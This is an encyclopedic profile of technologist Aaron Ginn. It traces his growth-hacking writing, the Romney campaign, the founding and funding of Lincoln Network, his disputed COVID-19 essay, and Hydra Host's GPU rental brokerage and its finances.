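# Aaron Ginn: from startup growth work and Lincoln Network to Hydra Host and AI policy writing

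## Startup growth work and the 2012 Romney campaign

Aaron Ginn is an American technologist who runs Hydra Host, a company whose software and brokerage help data centers rent out AI chips. He also co-founded the technology-policy group now called the Foundation for American Innovation. Before that, he worked on user growth at internet startups and on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. He argues publicly about who should get American AI chips while earning his living from the market for them. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that countries wanting the best AI technology must build on the American "stack", meaning American chips and their accompanying software.

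In that argument, compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's guide, attributes their usefulness to parallel processing, or doing many calculations at once. Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The rules on AI chips change often. In January 2026, for example, new licensing reopened a path for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, just as interest grew in Congress in restricting remote access to such chips through the cloud, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

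In 2012 Ginn's subject was a different one: how startups get users.

### How growth hacking works

Growth hacking is the practice of winning users for an online product through measured experiments on the product more than through advertising. Sean Ellis, a marketer who advised startups, coined the term "growth hacker" in 2010 in a post about hiring on his blog, Startup Marketing. He complained that young companies looked for a vice president of marketing who could write strategic plans and manage outside vendors, when they needed someone who judged every activity by its effect on growth. He added that before hiring a growth hacker, a company should already have a product that people want and an efficient way of turning visitors into customers.

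Ellis described a procedure of ranking ideas, testing them, keeping the ones the numbers support, cutting the rest, and repeating the process as fast as possible.

A team starts by choosing a metric, one number that measures whether the business is doing better. It then maps the funnel, the series of steps between a first visit and regular use, and counts how many people drop out at each. Technori, a site for entrepreneurs, noted that founders tend instead to watch traffic, sign-ups and revenue without knowing what happens in between. Once the team finds a step that loses a lot of people, it changes something there and runs an A/B test. A random half of new users get the old version and the other half get the new one over the same days, so the change is the only systematic difference between the groups. If the new version does better on the chosen metric, everyone gets it.

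In an invented example, a photo-sharing app gets 10,000 visitors in a normal week. Of these, 2,000 sign up, 800 of those upload a photo, and 200 are still using the app a week later. The team wants to raise that last number. Most new members never upload anything, so the team works on that step. It shows 1,000 of the week's new members the old, blank home page and the other 1,000 a button that pulls in a picture from their phone. With the old page, 400 upload and 100 stay. With the button, 500 upload and 125 stay. The rise in uploads is too large to be luck, but the rise in members who stay could still be, so the test should run for another week. If the totals then stand at 200 against 250, chance becomes a poor explanation and the team gives everyone the button. The app now keeps about 250 new users a week instead of 200, without buying any advertising.

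The example that made the term "growth hacking" famous was a feature of Airbnb, the home-rental site, that let hosts copy their listings to Craigslist, a classified-ads site with tens of millions of users. *Growth Hacker is the new VP Marketing* (Chen, 2012) analyzes how it could have been built. The feature took more engineering than adding a button because Craigslist offered no public interface for other companies' software. But Craigslist gave every unfinished ad its own web address and tied the ad's details to that address, not to the user's browser. Andrew Chen reasoned that a program could therefore open a new ad, fill in the form and give the address to the host, who only had to publish it. The program would also need the codes for every Craigslist region, and it could replace Craigslist's anonymous reply address with a link back to Airbnb. The next step would be to measure what share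 of hosts finished posting and what share of the people who clicked through completed a transaction. Chen was working from outside Airbnb and admitted that he did not know how much the company gained, so the case shows ingenious engineering but is not evidence that growth hacking works.

Chen's essay still spread the term. Ellis wrote later that year, in Startup Marketing's *The Risks of Growth Hacking and How to Build Authentic Sustainable Growth*, that the phrase had not gained much popularity until the essay appeared. His condition that a startup have a good product first spread less well. *Common Growth Hacking Myths (and How Growth Actually Works)*, a history of the idea by the marketing-training company CXL, reports about 2,400 shares for Chen's April essay and 182 for his September follow-up, which told startups that they did not need a growth hacker until their product was working.

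### Ginn's jobs, articles and conference

Ginn got into growth work at a company with three months of cash left, according to Autopilot's *Aaron Ginn is Growth Hacking Silicon Valley and Washington DC* (2017), an interview on a software vendor's blog. It says he ran experiments on activating and keeping first-time users, and that within nine months the company had raised a bridge round and then a Series A, its first large venture investment. The interview credits the rescue to his "newly minted growth skills" but doesn't name the company or give any figures. It is also the fullest account of his two better-known jobs.

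In 2012 Ginn became head of growth at StumbleUpon, a service that recommended web pages to its users, where he was to rebuild the product team's infrastructure. He had run whatever experiments he liked at smaller companies, but at StumbleUpon he had to negotiate tests on features that other teams owned. The site also had years of old code that needed reworking. In 2014 he joined Everlane, an online clothing retailer, as growth product manager. He helped build a product team that included data scientists, performance marketers and designers, and helped set the direction for much of the company's website and mobile app. He told Autopilot that before Everlane he "didn't really care about brand", but the company cared about it a great deal, and he came to think the tension was healthy.

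He is known in the field more for his writing than for either job. Between September and December 2012 he published a six-part series on TechCrunch, a technology news site, based on interviews with people who did growth work. In the first article, *Defining A Growth Hacker* (2012), he complained that most companies trying to hire growth hackers knew only that they "get users". Ginn defined them by temperament, as creative, curious people who love data. He wanted them to ignore "vanity metrics", which look impressive but don't affect whether a business succeeds, and focus on the numbers that do.

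The later articles are more concrete. In the third, for TechCrunch (2012), Jesse Farmer, a co-founder of Everlane, gave the example of a change at Tumblr, a blogging service, that let outside software make one user follow another. Farmer called the news "a Bat Signal for any growth hacker" and thought it would probably mean nothing to the average marketer. The fourth instalment of TechCrunch's *Defining A Growth Hacker* (2012) argued that growth had to be part of a company's culture from the first day, and that the founder was the best person to make it so, because a growth team added later would conflict with established development habits.

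In The Next Web's *Build it and they won't come* (October 2012), Ginn explained why growth hacking had caught on. Every new channel for reaching people starts cheap, he argued, and then competitors crowd in. He cited a statistic from Chen that the share of people who clicked on a web advertisement had fallen from a high of 78 percent in 1994 to 0.05 percent on Facebook in 2011. He also pointed to Viddy and SocialCam, two video apps that grew quickly by posting through Facebook until Facebook changed its rules and their traffic fell. He concluded that a stronger distribution strategy can beat a superior product, as VHS had beaten Betamax. But the video apps lost their distribution because they relied on Facebook, so their example supports owning a channel, or making a product people would seek out anyway, as much as it supports growth hacking. Ginn partly acknowledged this when he called growth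 from a product that fails to keep its users a "leaky bucket".

A simpler complaint was that growth hacking is marketing under a new name. Ginn thought this explained nothing because it didn't account for why the new name had spread so fast. In the last article of the series, he distinguished the two by method, writing that marketers go out and bring people in, while growth hackers get growth from the way people use the product and from repeated changes to it. Others in the same circle never accepted the distinction. Gagan Biyani, who ran a food startup, wrote in 2013 that a growth hacker "really is just a marketer" with different challenges and tools, according to CXL. Common usage came to match Biyani's view, and by 2017 Ginn more or less agreed, telling Autopilot that most of what people now called growth was marketing and that there were very few true hacks.

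In *Growth Hacking*, his profile on a site where people book calls with advisers, Ginn describes himself as "one of the founding members" of the growth hacking movement and writes that he "launched the first conference" on it. The conference took place on 26 October 2012 in Menlo Park, California, and sold out within two weeks, with more than 250 people due to attend. But six days before the event, The Next Web's *The Growth Hackers conference aims to help marketers effectively use data* (2012) called Ginn "one of the organizers", and the conference's own description on the course site Udemy names Erin Turner and Biyani as its co-founders. Ginn probably helped to organize a conference that other people founded.

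The larger claim that Ginn co-founded the growth hacking movement is also overstated. It appears in the Federalist Society's *Aaron Ginn*, a speaker biography, but the society notes that its contributors usually supply such biographies themselves. Autopilot credits his series with giving the movement "a name and a face", but says a few lines later that Ellis coined the name. Ginn himself, in his first TechCrunch article, credited Ellis with the title and Chen with the demand for people who held it. Ginn was an early explainer of the idea and, for a while, probably the most prominent one.

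### The Romney campaign and its turnout app

Accounts of Ginn's work for Romney give little detail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Aaron Ginn* (2023) lists him only as a member of the 2012 campaign, and his adviser profile says he worked on growth. The Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley*, from about 2017, calls him Romney's "brand growth guru in Boston" and says he defined growth hacking before he took the job. That order is hard to reconcile with the dates. His first TechCrunch article came out on 2 September 2012, about nine weeks before the election, and in late October he was helping to organise a conference in California. None of these accounts dates the job, so he may have done both at once or finished in Boston before the series began.

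The campaign's best-known software was an app for getting supporters to the polls on election day. According to Kopytoff (2014), in the Fortune article *Silicon Valley’s conservatives try to up their game*, volunteers at polling stations would use the app to tell the local campaign when turnout was low, and campaign workers would then flood those precincts with calls urging people to vote. The app crashed repeatedly on election day. Kopytoff blames poor design and too little testing, and counts the failure among the technical weaknesses that contributed to the Republicans' defeat, but he doesn't estimate how many votes were lost as a result.

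Election Day was very poorly suited to the way Ginn was used to working. A startup can replace a bad sign-up page within two days, but a turnout app has its full load of users only once, so all of the testing has to come first.

Speaking to Fortune nearly two years later, Ginn blamed management. He said the campaign had plenty of very smart people, but those in charge did not know how to build a startup or a product, and "they didn't know how to manage engineers". This fits the inadequate testing that Kopytoff reports, which often happens when managers don't know what software needs. Ginn had already made nearly the same point about companies in his fourth TechCrunch article, arguing that growth work fails if the people at the top don't understand it. His explanation deserves slightly less weight because none of these accounts places him on the team that built the app, and by September 2014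 he was promoting an organisation that offered to fix the problem he described.

The idea for that organisation follows quite directly from Ginn's view that the Romney campaign had talent and wasted it. On that account, hiring talented people was not enough. The party also needed to learn how technology companies work, through lasting contact with people who had worked in them. Such people were hard to find. Kopytoff reported that few technology workers sympathised with conservative causes, and that campaign managers were attached to older tactics such as direct mail. Ginn answered that Silicon Valley held more conservatives and libertarians than people supposed, and that most of them kept quiet about it. In *Republican Reboot*, a 2014 article for the Ripon Forum, a Republican magazine, Ginn, Abrams and Johnson wrote that their side had been slow to develop technology products and "desperately"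 needed young minds from places like Silicon Valley.

Ginn also brought a habit from growth work to the campaign. He told Autopilot that running experiments all day had taught him to weigh impact against cost, an approach he called "basically the opposite worldview of people in politics". After the campaign he returned to Silicon Valley, and in 2013 he founded Lincoln Labs with Chris Abrams and Garrett Johnson, another Romney campaign veteran, to bring Silicon Valley and politics together.

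## Lincoln Network and the Foundation for American Innovation

Lincoln Labs started as a spare-time project while Ginn and Garrett Johnson worked full-time at startups. They knew that other conservatives worked in technology but had no easy way to meet them. "There wasn't a meet up group. So we decided to create one," Johnson said in HuffPost's 2014 article *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right*.

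Accounts of the founding date differ by a year. Ginn and colleagues wrote that they founded the group in 2013, and Kopytoff gives the same year. Foundation for American Innovation's *About* now gives 2014. The organisation's tax filing for 2022, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, also lists 2014 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal home. Most likely the founders began holding events in 2013 and set up the nonprofit the next year.

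The third founder, Chris Abrams, was a software engineer at StumbleUpon, where Ginn ran growth. By July 2017, the group's website listed only two of its co-founders, Johnson as executive director and Ginn as president, according to SourceWatch's *Lincoln Network* page. SourceWatch is a wiki run by the Center for Media and Democracy, a left-leaning watchdog.

Johnson knew Washington much better than Ginn did. He had worked for Florida governor Jeb Bush and Indiana senator Richard Lugar, as Roller reported in *What Exactly Is a 'Conservatarian'?* (2014). He handled oversight of Afghanistan, Pakistan and Haiti on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and studied migration at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Garrett Johnson*. He also co-founded SendHub, a startup that launched in 2011 with backing from the startup investor Y Combinator.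 Lincoln Labs aimed to bring people from startups into politics.

### Hackathons, Reboot and Deployed

In its first year, Lincoln Labs ran hackathons in San Francisco, Miami and Chicago and at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. At a hackathon, programmers form teams and build a working prototype in a day or two. According to Roller, the teams worked on problems including online voting, language learning in schools, city planning and government transparency. The group also held meet-ups and, by the founders' account, built a national database of more than 3,000 "conservatarian" technologists.

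That word joined "conservative" to "libertarian", and Johnson declined to define it further. He told Roller that the group cared more about measurable action than theory, and that people in Silicon Valley settle arguments with data, while people in politics use rhetoric. Ginn had described growth work in similar terms. In practice, the group favoured low spending and small government, worried about surveillance by the National Security Agency, and mostly avoided social issues.

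Its first large event was Reboot, a conference in San Francisco in July 2014. Kopytoff put attendance at around 200, many of them panelists, sponsors and journalists. About 60 more people competed in a hackathon with a $10,000 first prize. The main draw was Rand Paul, the Republican senator from Kentucky, who wanted to throw out rules protecting taxi owners from Uber and have public school students take online courses from Khan Academy. Ginn considered it a victory just to get a couple of hundred conservatives into one room in San Francisco to talk about technology. "No one thought these people existed," he said.

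Ginn had spent 2012 telling startups to ignore vanity metrics, which by his own definition include attendance and database size. Neither shows whether conservative campaigns ended up with better software. Before Reboot, Johnson promised HuffPost that "real software will be built", but Kopytoff, writing two months after the event, doesn't mention any software that people went on to use. Reboot did give conservatives their first event aimed squarely at people who build digital tools, according to HuffPost.

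The harshest review was *Homophobia, racism and the Kochs* (Ames, 2014), published on the technology site Pando. Much of it concerns what the libertarian magazine Reason printed about South Africa in the 1970s. Reason's online editor was speaking at Reboot, but this material has little bearing on Lincoln Labs. Ames also asked why a conference courting Silicon Valley had given a keynote to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican congresswoman who had co-sponsored a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage. The question was fair, since some of the group's members were evangelical Christians who cared about abortion and marriage, while others cared only about the size of government. According to Kopytoff, when someone raised the problem at the conference, nobody had a clear answer.

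By 2017 the group had renamed itself Lincoln Network and had a more practical offering called Deployed, which let conservative organisations use programmers' spare time. Ginn told the Washington Examiner that a conservative engineer at Google probably wouldn't leave to work at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because it might hurt his career, but he could help Heritage at night through Lincoln. The work included web design, analytics and messaging, and SourceWatch names DonorsTrust and the Institute for Humane Studies among the recipients. Deployed was a better answer than Reboot to the problem Ginn had seen on the Romney campaign, because it put engineers to work on a particular organisation's software. But it remained small. Lincoln's 2022 tax filing lists it as a wholly owned consulting company with income of about $19,000 for the year.

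Fabius Labs is a separate, for-profit product consultancy in Dallas. Its profile on the hiring site Arc lists no founders and mentions no connection to Ginn or Lincoln.

### Who paid for it

Most of the early money came from the political network of Charles and David Koch, the businessmen who funded many libertarian and Republican causes. Kopytoff reported that Lincoln Labs got most of its funding from Generation Opportunity, a group aimed at young voters, which got much of its own from Freedom Partners, a group with ties to the Kochs. Reboot also had corporate sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, which Kopytoff noted needed allies in both parties to help shape regulation. In 2015 the Charles Koch Foundation gave Lincoln $250,000, which SourceWatch calculates was over 44 percent of the group's $566,305 revenue that year.

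SourceWatch also repeats a more serious accusation, quoting the Guardian as saying that certain activities "arguably cross the line into lobbying". The quotation comes from a December 2013 article by Ed Pilkington and Suzanne Goldenberg about fundraising proposals from members of the State Policy Network, an association of state-level conservative think tanks. Lincoln was an associate member by 2017, but in December 2013 it did not yet exist as a legal entity, and its policy team was more than four years away. The SourceWatch passage describes the association in general and isn't evidence that Lincoln lobbied for anyone.

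According to the same page, Tracie Sharp, who ran the State Policy Network, told its members in private that "the grants are driven by donor intent". If that were true of Lincoln, its research would be worth much less. In *Lincoln’s 2018 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* (2019), the group said that it did not let donors set its policy positions and that it typically began work in an area before looking for funding. In 2018, foundations supplied 75 percent of its funding, individuals 16 percent and corporations 9 percent. No funder accounted for more than a tenth of the $2.4 million budget. Google, Facebook and other large platforms together gave about 1 percent, mostly by sponsoring events.

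The cap on any one donor's share is the most persuasive part of this, because a group can carry on after losing a tenth of its budget but may not be able to after losing 44 percent. The Koch foundation was still on the list of major supporters in 2019, but Lincoln no longer depended on it. In its statement for 2020, Lincoln Network reported that corporations supplied 27 percent of its $2.7 million budget, or roughly $730,000, up from about $216,000 in 2018. It still described itself as relying mainly on foundations, which was accurate, since they supplied 56 percent. But the major supporters it named were all foundations, so readers could not tell which companies had given money or what interest they had in its research.

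Later donors were also more politically varied than the Koch money suggests. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which is not a conservative funder, awarded $330,000 in 2021 for The Realignment, a podcast that Lincoln's Marshall Kosloff hosted with the journalist Saagar Enjeti, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation* (2021).

### The policy team

Lincoln published some research in its early years but had no policy team until it hired its first head of policy in July 2018. Two more people joined in March 2019, and by the time of the 2020 funding statement the team had seven members, who worked on education technology, cybersecurity and China's use of technology to gain influence abroad. On regulating large platforms, the group favoured interoperability, meaning that users of one service can communicate or share data with users of another. According to InfluenceWatch, a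 site that profiles advocacy groups, Lincoln argued that the industry could lead the move to interoperability voluntarily and that it would increase competition and consumer choice.

The community work continued alongside the research, but more quietly than in the days of Reboot. In January 2020, The Washington Times (2020) described quarterly, invitation-only gatherings of engineers, software developers and activists in Menlo Park.

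Ginn's role is easier to see in the group's community work. He co-founded the group, served as its president, and explained it to reporters at Reboot and afterward. A team that arrived five years after the start developed the policy positions, which are weak evidence of his own views. His first widely read policy argument did not come from Lincoln's research.

### The COVID-19 essay

On 20 March 2020, Ginn published the essay *Evidence over hysteria* on the blogging site Medium, arguing that panic about COVID-19 was spreading faster than the disease (Ginn, 2020). He called total case counts a "vanity metric" and wanted to look at growth rates and severity instead. He also called for schools to reopen and, as the Daily Dot reported, wrote that "community-based spread and airborne transmission is not a threat".

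Medium removed the essay after about a day and 2.6 million views, while Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, was still posting his rebuttal on Twitter. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Bergstrom argued that Ginn misunderstood how viruses spread and had picked data to suit his thesis. In her Wall Street Journal article *The Lockdown Skeptic They Couldn't Silence*, Finley (2020) defended Ginn as a victim of censorship. She wrote that he was now sending daily briefings to officials and informally organising dissenting scientists. Ginn told her that critics had challenged only his interpretation of the data.

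Ginn's interpretation of how the virus spread was badly wrong. Community spread drove the American epidemic, which killed more than a million people. *How Does COVID-19 Spread?* (Bartoszko and Loeb, 2020) recounts that 241 scientists from 30 countries urged the World Health Organization in July 2020 to recognise the potential for airborne spread, which health agencies later accepted. Ginn had written that "data is data," and his error was to assume that skill with one kind of growth data carries over to another. National Review objected to Medium's deletion of the essay without endorsing his conclusions.

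### New leadership and a new name

In December 2021 the founders stopped running Lincoln Network, which had begun as a meet-up group. Johnson announced in *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021) that he would become chairman of the board and Ginn would join as a member, because the two were starting a venture-backed company, which became Hydra Host. Zach Graves, a Washington policy researcher and Lincoln's longtime head of policy, took over as executive director.

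In 2022, Graves's first year, Lincoln spent about $3.4 million on its programs, half of it on policy research, according to its accounts. Another 30 percent went to Lincoln Studio, which used donations to build software for policy and social problems. Events, the group's original purpose, received a little over a tenth. The rest paid for fellowships, some of which taught Silicon Valley professionals to be policy advocates. The organisation had 21 employees. Ginn was an unpaid board member who worked an estimated five hours a week, so Graves and his staff produced the research and software of that period.

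Lincoln Network changed its name in April 2023. In *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, Graves and Johnson (2023) explained that the group had started out connecting Washington with Silicon Valley through events but was now "not a network, but a central hub". They chose "American" partly in response to what they called rising digital authoritarianism abroad, and they listed competition with China among the main research subjects. Reboot, which had run in Miami in 2022, continued after the change of direction.

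Ginn and Johnson have both since left the board. The Foundation for American Innovation lists Ginn as a former member without giving a date or a reason. He may have reached the end of his term, since the board has staggered term limits. According to the foundation's *FAI Welcomes Kmele Foster, Michael Kratsios, and Tamara Winter to Board*, another member, Micah Davis, left because of those limits when Kratsios, US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, joined with two others.

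The appointment of Kratsios also shows a political change. In 2017 Johnson told the Washington Examiner that Trump's presidency helped recruitment, because people who thought Trump was crazy came to Lincoln to ask what a real conservative believed. FAI later drew on people who had worked for Trump. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, joined as a senior fellow after serving in the second Trump administration, FAI announced in *Dean Ball to Join FAI as Senior Fellow*.

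FAI generally takes no institutional positions, and its staff can disagree with one another in public. Its work on AI therefore reflects the views of the people who write it, and Ginn's op-eds on AI chips reflect his own.

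## Hydra Host: from crypto miners to AI data centers

Hydra Host started as an attempt to free businesses from dependence on a single cloud provider. Ginn and Garrett Johnson founded it in 2021 with Ariel Deschapell, formerly head of engineering at Lincoln Network. Ginn became chief executive, Johnson chief operating officer, and Deschapell head of product and technology. Deschapell had a background in Bitcoin and had written for CoinDesk and Bitcoin Magazine, according to Hydra Host's *Ariel Deschapell*. Hydra Host's *Beyond the Cloud* (2022) dates the company's first experiments to April 2021, about eight months before Ginn and Johnson stopped running Lincoln.

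### The first pitch and the turn to AI

A business that rents computing from Amazon usually builds its software around Amazon's databases and tools, so moving to another provider means rebuilding much of it. Hydra wanted to put a layer of software between customers and providers so that customers could pick a provider for each job by price, location or past reliability, and switch when they found a better offer.

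There were two ways to build such a layer. A "maximalist" broker connects the big clouds' full product catalogues, which keep growing. A "minimalist" one connects only the basics (computing, storage and networking) and rebuilds everything else on top. Hydra chose the minimalist design and admitted that it would not suit every customer at first. But a broker that needs only basic machines can add small independent data centers fairly easily. In December 2022, Hydra planned to start adding them in 2023.

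Refresh Miami, a site that covers the city's startups, reported that the venture firm Founders Fund led a $10 million seed round for Hydra, whose service at the time let customers run apps across several clouds and private data centers at once. Ginn's Federalist Society biography still describes Hydra as "eliminating cloud infrastructure lock-in".

*Nvidia is backing a startup that turns its own GPUs into a commodity* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Hydra started out serving crypto miners and then moved to AI, like the much larger cloud company CoreWeave. Refresh Miami's 2026 report on the company also names miners as its first customers. But Hydra's long description of its product in December 2022 doesn't mention mining. Miners were probably early customers for a product that Hydra was pitching to software companies in general.

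Hydra turned to AI in 2023. Its blog attacked the big cloud providers until May, and from October it was mostly about GPUs and bare metal (whole physical servers, each rented to one customer). On 29 October the company launched Brokkr, named after a blacksmith in Norse myth. Hydra Host's *Introducing Brokkr* (2023) described it as a "two sided marketplace" for high-performance computing and said that most of Nvidia's new H100 chips were selling out before they reached the import docks. Hydra kept its minimalist design, but its main customers were now AI companies.

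Crypto miners could make the same move because they already had sites with a lot of power, but they lacked nearly everything else. Deschapell, who moderated the panel *The Great Pivot* at Bitcoin 2026, said, "You don't have a customer in Bitcoin mining." A miner earns money by plugging in a machine, while an AI data center needs sales and support staff and faces large penalties if it misses the uptime promised in its contracts. Brent Whitehead, whose company Giga Energy builds power equipment for both industries, said that some mining sites don't even have a main circuit breaker on the box, while AI sites duplicate their switchboards and transformers. Many mining sites also have power contracts that depend on their being able to shut down when the grid is short of power, and AI customers won't accept those shutdowns.

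### How a data center makes money through Hydra

An independent data center has a building, power, cooling and sometimes servers. Traditionally it leased space to a cloud company that brought its own machines and customers. Renting out GPUs directly can pay better, but then the owner has to run a cloud business. Deschapell told Refresh Miami that independent owners have no software for this and no idea how to win customers.

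Brokkr is Hydra's software for managing servers. Once the owner connects a server, Brokkr can turn it on remotely, start it over the network and install the operating system a customer has chosen. It then monitors the hardware for faults, meters the customer's use and sends the bill. Hydra built Brokkr on Foreman, an open-source program for setting up servers, according to an older product page, Hydra Host's *Brokkr*.

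Hydra also finds renters. According to Hydra Host's *Brokkr. Monetization Platform for Bare Metal GPU Infrastructure*, owners can sign long contracts with Hydra's partners, list spare machines on Hydra's marketplace, or use Brokkr to serve their own customers. They can also sell idle hours as "interruptible" rentals, which are cheaper because the owner can take the machine back. The company's product summary lists the discount as 20 to 50 percent. Hydra had planned this option for 2024 and launched a test version in May 2025.

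Many of the renters are AI businesses, especially inference platforms, which run trained models for other companies and charge by use. Hydra takes a share of the rental payments. It also helps owners buy GPUs, find loans and design their sites.

In Hydra's deal with Duos Technologies, Duos installs and runs the physical data centers, Hydra handles the renting and operations, and the lender USD.AI supplies $98.1 million of debt over three years, according to CareerSource Northeast Florida. The rental contract should bring in about $176 million.

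### Why AI customers want bare metal

Cloud companies usually run a program called a hypervisor, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones for different customers. This works well for a website that needs a small part of a machine. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, and no other customer shares it. Serverside's *What a bare metal server actually is*, a vendor's explanation, gives predictability as the main benefit, ahead of raw speed. A hypervisor controls when each virtual machine gets the processor and how much of the network it can use, so one machine's performance can vary with what the others on the server are doing.

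The case for renting whole servers is fairly strong for AI training. A large training job uses every GPU on a server for days, leaving no spare capacity to share, and when many servers work in sync, one slow machine delays the others. Renting a whole server also appeals to companies that don't want their models or data on a shared machine. The case is weaker for someone who needs one GPU for an afternoon and would have to rent and look after a whole server.

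### What an idle server costs

A GPU server costs its owner nearly as much when idle as when busy, so profit depends heavily on utilisation, the share of hours that someone is paying for. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Massed Compute, gives a list price of $2.73 an hour for one H100 in October 2026. At that price, eight H100s bring in $21.84 an hour, or about $15,725 in a 30-day month with no idle time.

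The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose that Hydra keeps 10 percent of the rent, and that the loan, power and space cost the owner $7,000 a month whether or not anyone rents the server.

| Hours rented | Monthly rent | Hydra's share | Fixed costs | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at full price | $7,862 | $786 | $7,000 | $76 |
| 50% at full price, plus 30% at a 40% discount | $10,693 | $1,069 | $7,000 | $2,624 |
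| 80% at full price | $12,580 | $1,258 | $7,000 | $4,322 |

An owner who rents out half the hours just breaks even. Renting out 80 percent brings in 60 percent more revenue, and nearly all of the increase is profit. Even discounted hours are worth selling, which is why Hydra added interruptible rentals. A real owner would probably earn less, because $2.73 is the price customers see and the marketplace also has to make money.

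*Hydra Host*, a company profile updated in May 2026 on geo.sig.ai, puts utilisation across Hydra's network above 90 percent but doesn't explain who measured this or how.

### Funding and scale

The seed round dates from April 2022, according to Exa's *How Much Did Hydra Host Raise?* (2026), a machine-generated directory. Its size is uncertain. Refresh Miami reported $10 million, while TBPN Digest's *HydraHost raises $8M at a $500M SAFE cap to bring GPU rental* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, gives $8 million. Refresh Miami is the better source because it spoke to Johnson when the round closed and quoted him on how he would spend the money.

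In February 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Hydra raised another $8 million through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) with a $500 million valuation cap. Investors in a SAFE pay upfront and receive their shares at the next full funding round. The cap is the highest valuation at which their money converts into shares, not an agreed price for the company. Hydra Host's announcement (2025) confirms that Flume Ventures, the firm of Sun Microsystems co-founder Scott McNealy, led the round, but doesn't give the amount. The other investors included the heads of Crusoe and Sesterce, two companies that were also Hydra's customers.

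Hydra's GPU counts from this period are inconsistent. In the announcement, Hydra claimed 29,648 GPUs "under management". A day later, TBPN Digest reported 15,000 GPUs in 30 data centers. The higher figure is exactly eight times the 3,706 servers Hydra also reported, so someone seems to have multiplied the number of servers by eight. That total may include machines Hydra had sold or brokered but did not run. In June 2025, Hydra reported just over 20,000 GPUs at more than 40 data center partners, which fits a starting figure of 15,000 much better.

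In February 2025, Ginn's target was a million GPUs within two years. Deschapell's biography for the April 2026 panel still listed "20,000+", about 2 percent of that. The biography may have been out of date, but Hydra would have needed extraordinary growth in the remaining ten months to come close to the target.

Hydra's 2024 figures also raise concerns about its margins. The company reported that the total value of deals passing through it grew 331-fold while its revenue grew 18-fold. If both numbers are right, its revenue per dollar of deals fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been, probably because it began helping customers buy hardware, where a single order can be worth millions and the broker keeps very little.

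Hydra Host (2026) announced its largest round, a $100 million Series A led by Kindred Ventures, on 15 June 2026. Nvidia, ARK Invest, Comcast Ventures and Magnetar took part, and Founders Fund and Flume invested again. The Next Web, citing The Information, put the valuation at close to $800 million. Hydra said that more than 50 data centers were using Brokkr, but this time it did not say how many GPUs. It also published an endorsement from Verizon, which had completed a trial.

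Exa's directory listed no further funding round as of 1 December 2026. Hydra now claims more than 93 data center locations in an undated product summary, nearly double the June figure, though the company may be counting them differently.

Nvidia was working with Hydra Host before it was known to have invested in the company. Hydra Host (2025) announced on 11 June 2025 that Nvidia had named it an official cloud partner, and that it would supply GPUs to DGX Cloud Lepton, Nvidia's marketplace for developers. The first firm evidence of an investment is the Series A announcement a year later. Nvidia may have invested somewhat earlier, because the geo.sig.ai profile already listed it as a backer in May 2026 and described a $70 million Series A in March, which would make sense if the round closed in stages. But the profile also gives total funding of $148 million, more than the known rounds add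 up to, so March is only a possible date.

### Whether GPUs are still scarce

When Hydra announced its Series A, it claimed that the challenge in AI infrastructure was "no longer access to GPUs" but getting data centers running reliably and connecting them to customers. Less than six weeks earlier, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that chip production had become a "binding constraint", the main limit on how fast companies can add computing power. In 2024 and 2025, the main limit had usually been electricity.

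CNAS has good evidence that AI chips were in short supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, was running its 3-nanometre production lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Its chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and the memory used in AI chips was also scarce. Rental prices also suggested a shortage. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but the H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

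Hydra and CNAS are partly addressing different questions, since CNAS is asking how many new chips factories can make and Hydra is asking whether the owners of existing sites can use them. A data center with no sales staff could have idle GPUs even during a shortage. But if many GPUs were idle, their owners would undercut one another and rents would fall. Mills reports that the rent for an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip, rose from $0.88 to $0.97 an hour on Massed Compute's marketplace in September 2026, three months after Hydra's announcement.

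Hydra's own material also undercuts the claim. *AI Factory Accelerator*, a page selling help to new data centers, warns that getting chips like Nvidia's B200 "isn't easy" for independent operators. In the Series A announcement, the chief executive of Parasail, an inference platform, thanked Hydra for help with "the tough waters of purchasing" GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *GPU infrastructure management startup Hydra Host raises $100M* (2026) described the company as trying to solve a shortage that had made GPUs extremely expensive.

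CNAS is right about the supply of GPUs. Hydra's narrower point is that an owner who already has the chips may still not know how to run them to the standard AI companies expect.

### What a downturn would do

The Next Web read Hydra's claim as a bet that the shortage is ending. By that reasoning, if computing power becomes a commodity like electricity, money will move from those who own chips to those who match chips with customers. The Next Web also warned that a marketplace with thin margins does well in a boom but suffers badly in a bust, and said the rush of money into GPUs looked like a cycle near its top.

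Hydra has some protection because it doesn't own most of the GPUs. If rents fell by a third and the server in the example stayed 80 percent rented, Hydra's monthly share would drop from $1,258 to $839, while the owner's profit would drop from $4,322 to $548. If the server also sat idle more often, the owner couldn't cover the loan.

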